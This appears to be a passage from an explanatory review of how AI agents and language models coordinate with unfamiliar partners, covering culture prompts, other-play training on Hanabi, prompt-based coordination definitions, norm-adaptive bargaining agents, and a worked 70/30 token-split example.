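The culture prompt also raised the pooled answers of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss to or above the human score. Most pairs in this pool come from different families, so the families probably moved closer together. The prompt seems to have done this mainly by changing the models' defaults, since agreement rose about as much or more when models simply picked an option they preferred.

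The prompt failed on the question with four American states and Ontario. The saliency prompt led the models to Ontario, the odd one out, and thinking about culture did not lead them to Florida, which people trying to match usually chose. The index rose to 4.96 for picking and 4.75 for guessing, out of a maximum of 5, but was only 2.86 for coordinating. Two models would therefore have matched about 99% of the time when told to choose freely, but only about 57% of the time when told to match. Aharon and colleagues point out that 2.86 is almost the human score of 2.88, but the models and the people agreed on different places, and a model that chose Ontario would have missed most human partners.

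Nobody could have known in advance that this question needed a different prompt from the others. The culture prompt also names the partner's city, which a model meeting a stranger may not know. Aharon and colleagues accept that the gains show alignment with what stands out to one population, not to everyone. Two developers could get around this by agreeing that their models will always answer as if both players came from Nottingham. In a pure matching game, the choice of city would matter little as long as both models had the same picture of it.

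Advice of this kind had mixed effects on the Bargaining Table, where two players divide discs on a board. The saliency prompt instructed GPT-oss to prefer discs that the other player was unlikely to want. With the 20B model, the human partner's score rose from 18.8 to 26.4 points and the model's own fell from 28.5 to 24.3, a small gain for the pair. A disc can be central or extreme without this suggesting which player should have it, and the all-features prompt cut the pair's total from 47.3 to 36.5.

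### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues developed other-play in 2020 for agents that learn games by trial and error. They imagined several designers whose agents must work together in games nobody has specified yet, and asked "what learning rule should these designers agree on?"

In ordinary self-play, training looks for a pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

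the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ,

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after one of them.

In Cat and Dog, for example, swapping "on" and "off" changes no payoffs. If an agent learns "light on means cat", its partner reads the light the other way in half of their training games, so the agent learns to remove the wall instead.

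Hu and colleagues tested the method on full Hanabi, where shuffling the five colours leaves the game unchanged. The table shows average scores out of 25. In the last two rows, agents also had to predict whether a card was playable, which encouraged them to rely on what they knew for certain.

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
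| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered scores with a familiar partner and greatly raised them with an unfamiliar one. It also seemed to help with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Different people played each deck with the two agents, and the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

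The method removes only the conventions that its list of relabellings covers. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change that code, and a partner that did not know it would not understand the hint. The designers must also supply the list. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that even the best possible algorithm for the task as Hu and colleagues defined it has to break some ties arbitrarily, which the task was meant to rule out.

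Developers seem able to share the rule without sharing their code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play with different network designs and training settings, and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. But one team wrote all the versions, for one game and with one underlying learning algorithm, so the test does not cover how two companies might interpret the same rule differently.

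### Putting the rule in the prompt

Language models usually play a game from its description, without training on it. Hayler and colleagues therefore moved the shared rule into the prompt, in a text they call a coordination-friendly definition. Both developers would give their models the same short text about how to treat an unknown partner, with no mention of any particular game.

The researchers wrote the first version by hand. Under it, a model should check before acting whether it is relying on a signal that it could replace with an equally good one, or on a division of roles that two similar players could swap. If so, it should do something else. They add that most actions rely on some convention, so the model has to judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential.

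A computer search found the second version. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a definition, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs to play two games. A critic, also a language model, then revised any program that broke the definition. The search scored each definition by how well the revised programs played with one another, and dropped definitions that another one beat. After 20 rounds, it produced a single sentence about a third as long as the handwritten text. This sentence recommends actions that still make sense under several plausible readings by the partner, and warns against those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

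With the handwritten definition, models that chose their moves one at a time succeeded in every game of Cat and Dog. All sixteen pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 points each time, because Alice always removed the wall. The definition also stopped longer reasoning from lowering scores. GPT-5 mini at high effort averaged 0.86 without the definition and 4.92 with it.

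Hayler and colleagues conclude that worked examples from three other games did substantially worse than the definition, but with the examples, pairs from different families had an average score of 4.83. The scores imply that 3 of those 60 games ended in a wrong guess, down from 10 without any help, so the examples may have helped quite a lot. Five games per pairing is too few to be sure.

### What caution costs

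The results were more mixed in other games. The table shows average scores without and with the handwritten definition when a model played a copy of itself.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ten rounds of signalling with shapes | 95.8 → 50.0 | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Grid with prizes along the diagonal | 0.62 → 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Card game with one perfect code | 7.38 → 8.22 | 8.92 → 7.64 |
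| Crossing a fragile bridge | −149.7 → −15.9 | −13.0 → −13.7 |

The second row shows the definition's main drawback. In this game Alice can reveal the right lever for a safe 5 points per round, or signal it with a shape for a possible 10. Two players who guess blindly in the first round will know afterwards what the shapes mean, so they can expect about 90 points out of 100. With the definition, both models took the safe 5 points in all ten rounds. Grok lost nearly half its points, but Hayler and colleagues still count this as fewer coordination failures, because in this game they count only a total of 49.5 or less as a failure.

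In the bridge game, the definition has a different drawback. The bridge collapses if both agents stay on it for more than one turn in a row, so one of them has to wait. Judging from Grok's scores, the bridge collapsed in about 7 of 50 games without the definition and in none with it. But the definition also discourages agents from choosing who goes first, and in 15 of the 50 games with it, the pair still scored badly because each agent waited for the other.

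Programs benefited less. When different models wrote the two programs, the average score in Cat and Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and the programs also agreed on the lever with the higher payoff in the game with the big red arrow. Hayler and colleagues found little improvement elsewhere, which they attribute to programs that did not allow for unusual situations.

In two games the definition made the programs clearly worse. In the symmetrical card game, the average for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, less than the 8 they could have got by always playing safe. On the grid with prizes, it fell from 0.93 to 0.73. A rule against arbitrary conventions also excludes useful ones, such as the alphabetical code that the programs had used in the card game, which was a focal point the models shared.

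The automatically discovered definition did better than the handwritten one when Grok chose its moves one at a time. It also modestly improved results for programs written by different models, but not for separate programs written by the same model. Neither definition raised scores in the smaller version of Hanabi.

Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution a smaller problem than too much confidence. That is reasonable for a single game with a heavy penalty, but less reasonable when the players have ten rounds to learn from each other.

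### Accepting more than one principle

Avoiding arbitrary choices does not help much when each side has a good reason for what it wants. For such cases, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent accepts a set of welfare functions and starts by following one of them. If its partner seems to be following another welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set. If its partner seems to be selfish, the agent punishes it.

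In the repeated choice between Bach and Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. The researchers also tested a game where players collect coins on a grid. Always taking the shared coins gives the largest total but favours one player, so an agent that dislikes inequality wants the other player to take some extra coins. In the table, a score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two principles. The rows show what one player accepts, and the columns show the same for the other.

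| | Largest total | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pairing scored only 0.12, and making either player flexible raised the score to at least 0.69. The opposite mismatch scored 0.92, so the disagreement seriously hurt performance in only one of the two role assignments.

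Flexible agents invite exploitation. Suppose player 1 accepts either concert and player 2 insists on Stravinsky. Player 1 gets 2 points per round instead of the 4 it would get if both chose Bach. It would get nothing by insisting on Bach, so giving way is sensible once it knows that player 2 is firm. But a developer who expects flexible partners has a reason to build a firm agent, and two firm agents that insist on different concerts get nothing.

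Stastny and colleagues claim that accepting extra principles never leaves either player worse off. This is true against a firm partner, but a player facing a flexible one might have done better by holding out. They recognise a general tradeoff between robustness and exploitability, which they argue no agent can escape entirely. An agent that does well with many kinds of partner must sometimes accept less than it could have held out for, and a partner can exploit that.

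Their agents also had advantages that a language model may lack. They played repeatedly, knew each other's payoffs, and chose from a short list of principles that the researchers had written.

### Trying the remedies on the 70/30 split

In the earlier example, model A always demands 50 of the 100 tokens, while model B demands what its role contributed (70 in role 1 and 30 in role 2), so their demands exceed the total whenever B has role 1. Nobody has tested any of the three remedies on this game, but we can work out their likely effects.

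Imitating the same people would prevent the clash if both models named the group's most common demand. In the experiment with aces, the most common demand in both positions was half the money, even after an uneven deal. Two models that copied it would each ask for 50 and collect all the money between them. If each model imitated a randomly chosen person, they would also copy the group's disagreements, and only about 29% of those players' demands would have fitted together exactly. The choice of group matters more here than in a matching game. Imitating a group that favours equal shares would leave the larger contributor 20 tokens worse off, so the two developers may want their models to imitate different people.

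Other-play was designed for players who share every gain, so it does not apply directly. Its central idea would suggest 50 each if the contributions are mere labels, because swapping them leaves the payoffs of the demand game unchanged. But A and B disagree about whether the contributions are mere labels. The handwritten definition does not resolve this disagreement either. Neither equal nor proportional shares could be swapped for an equally good opposite, so a model could use either one and appear to satisfy the definition.

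The automatically discovered definition is more useful because it points to the cautious demands of 50 in role 1 and 30 in role 2. The table shows average tokens per game when a cautious model C makes these demands and the players take each role equally often.

| Pair | First player | Second player | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| C and A | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| C and B | 40 | 50 | 90 |
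| C and C | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Caution prevents every clash between these principles, even if only one developer adopts it. Against a partner with a different principle, C earns more than A or B would. But C always earns 40 while a firm partner earns 50, so each developer would prefer the other to be cautious.

Accepting both principles doesn't help in a single round, because an agent discovers the disagreement only when the demands clash. It works well in repeated play. If two flexible agents choose between the principles at random and choose again after every mismatch, they will mismatch about once on average. Each mismatch wastes an average of 60 tokens, which is a small loss over ten rounds with 1,000 tokens to divide.

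A flexible agent would then give 20 tokens per round to any partner that held out for whichever principle favoured it. The agent's list of principles limits these demands somewhat, since none of them would justify a demand for 90. But a partner could argue for proportional shares whenever it had contributed 70, and for equal shares whenever it had contributed 30. Each demand would look principled by itself, and the partner would average almost 60 tokens a round over long games. The flexible agent would notice only if it remembered how its partner had behaved in the other role.
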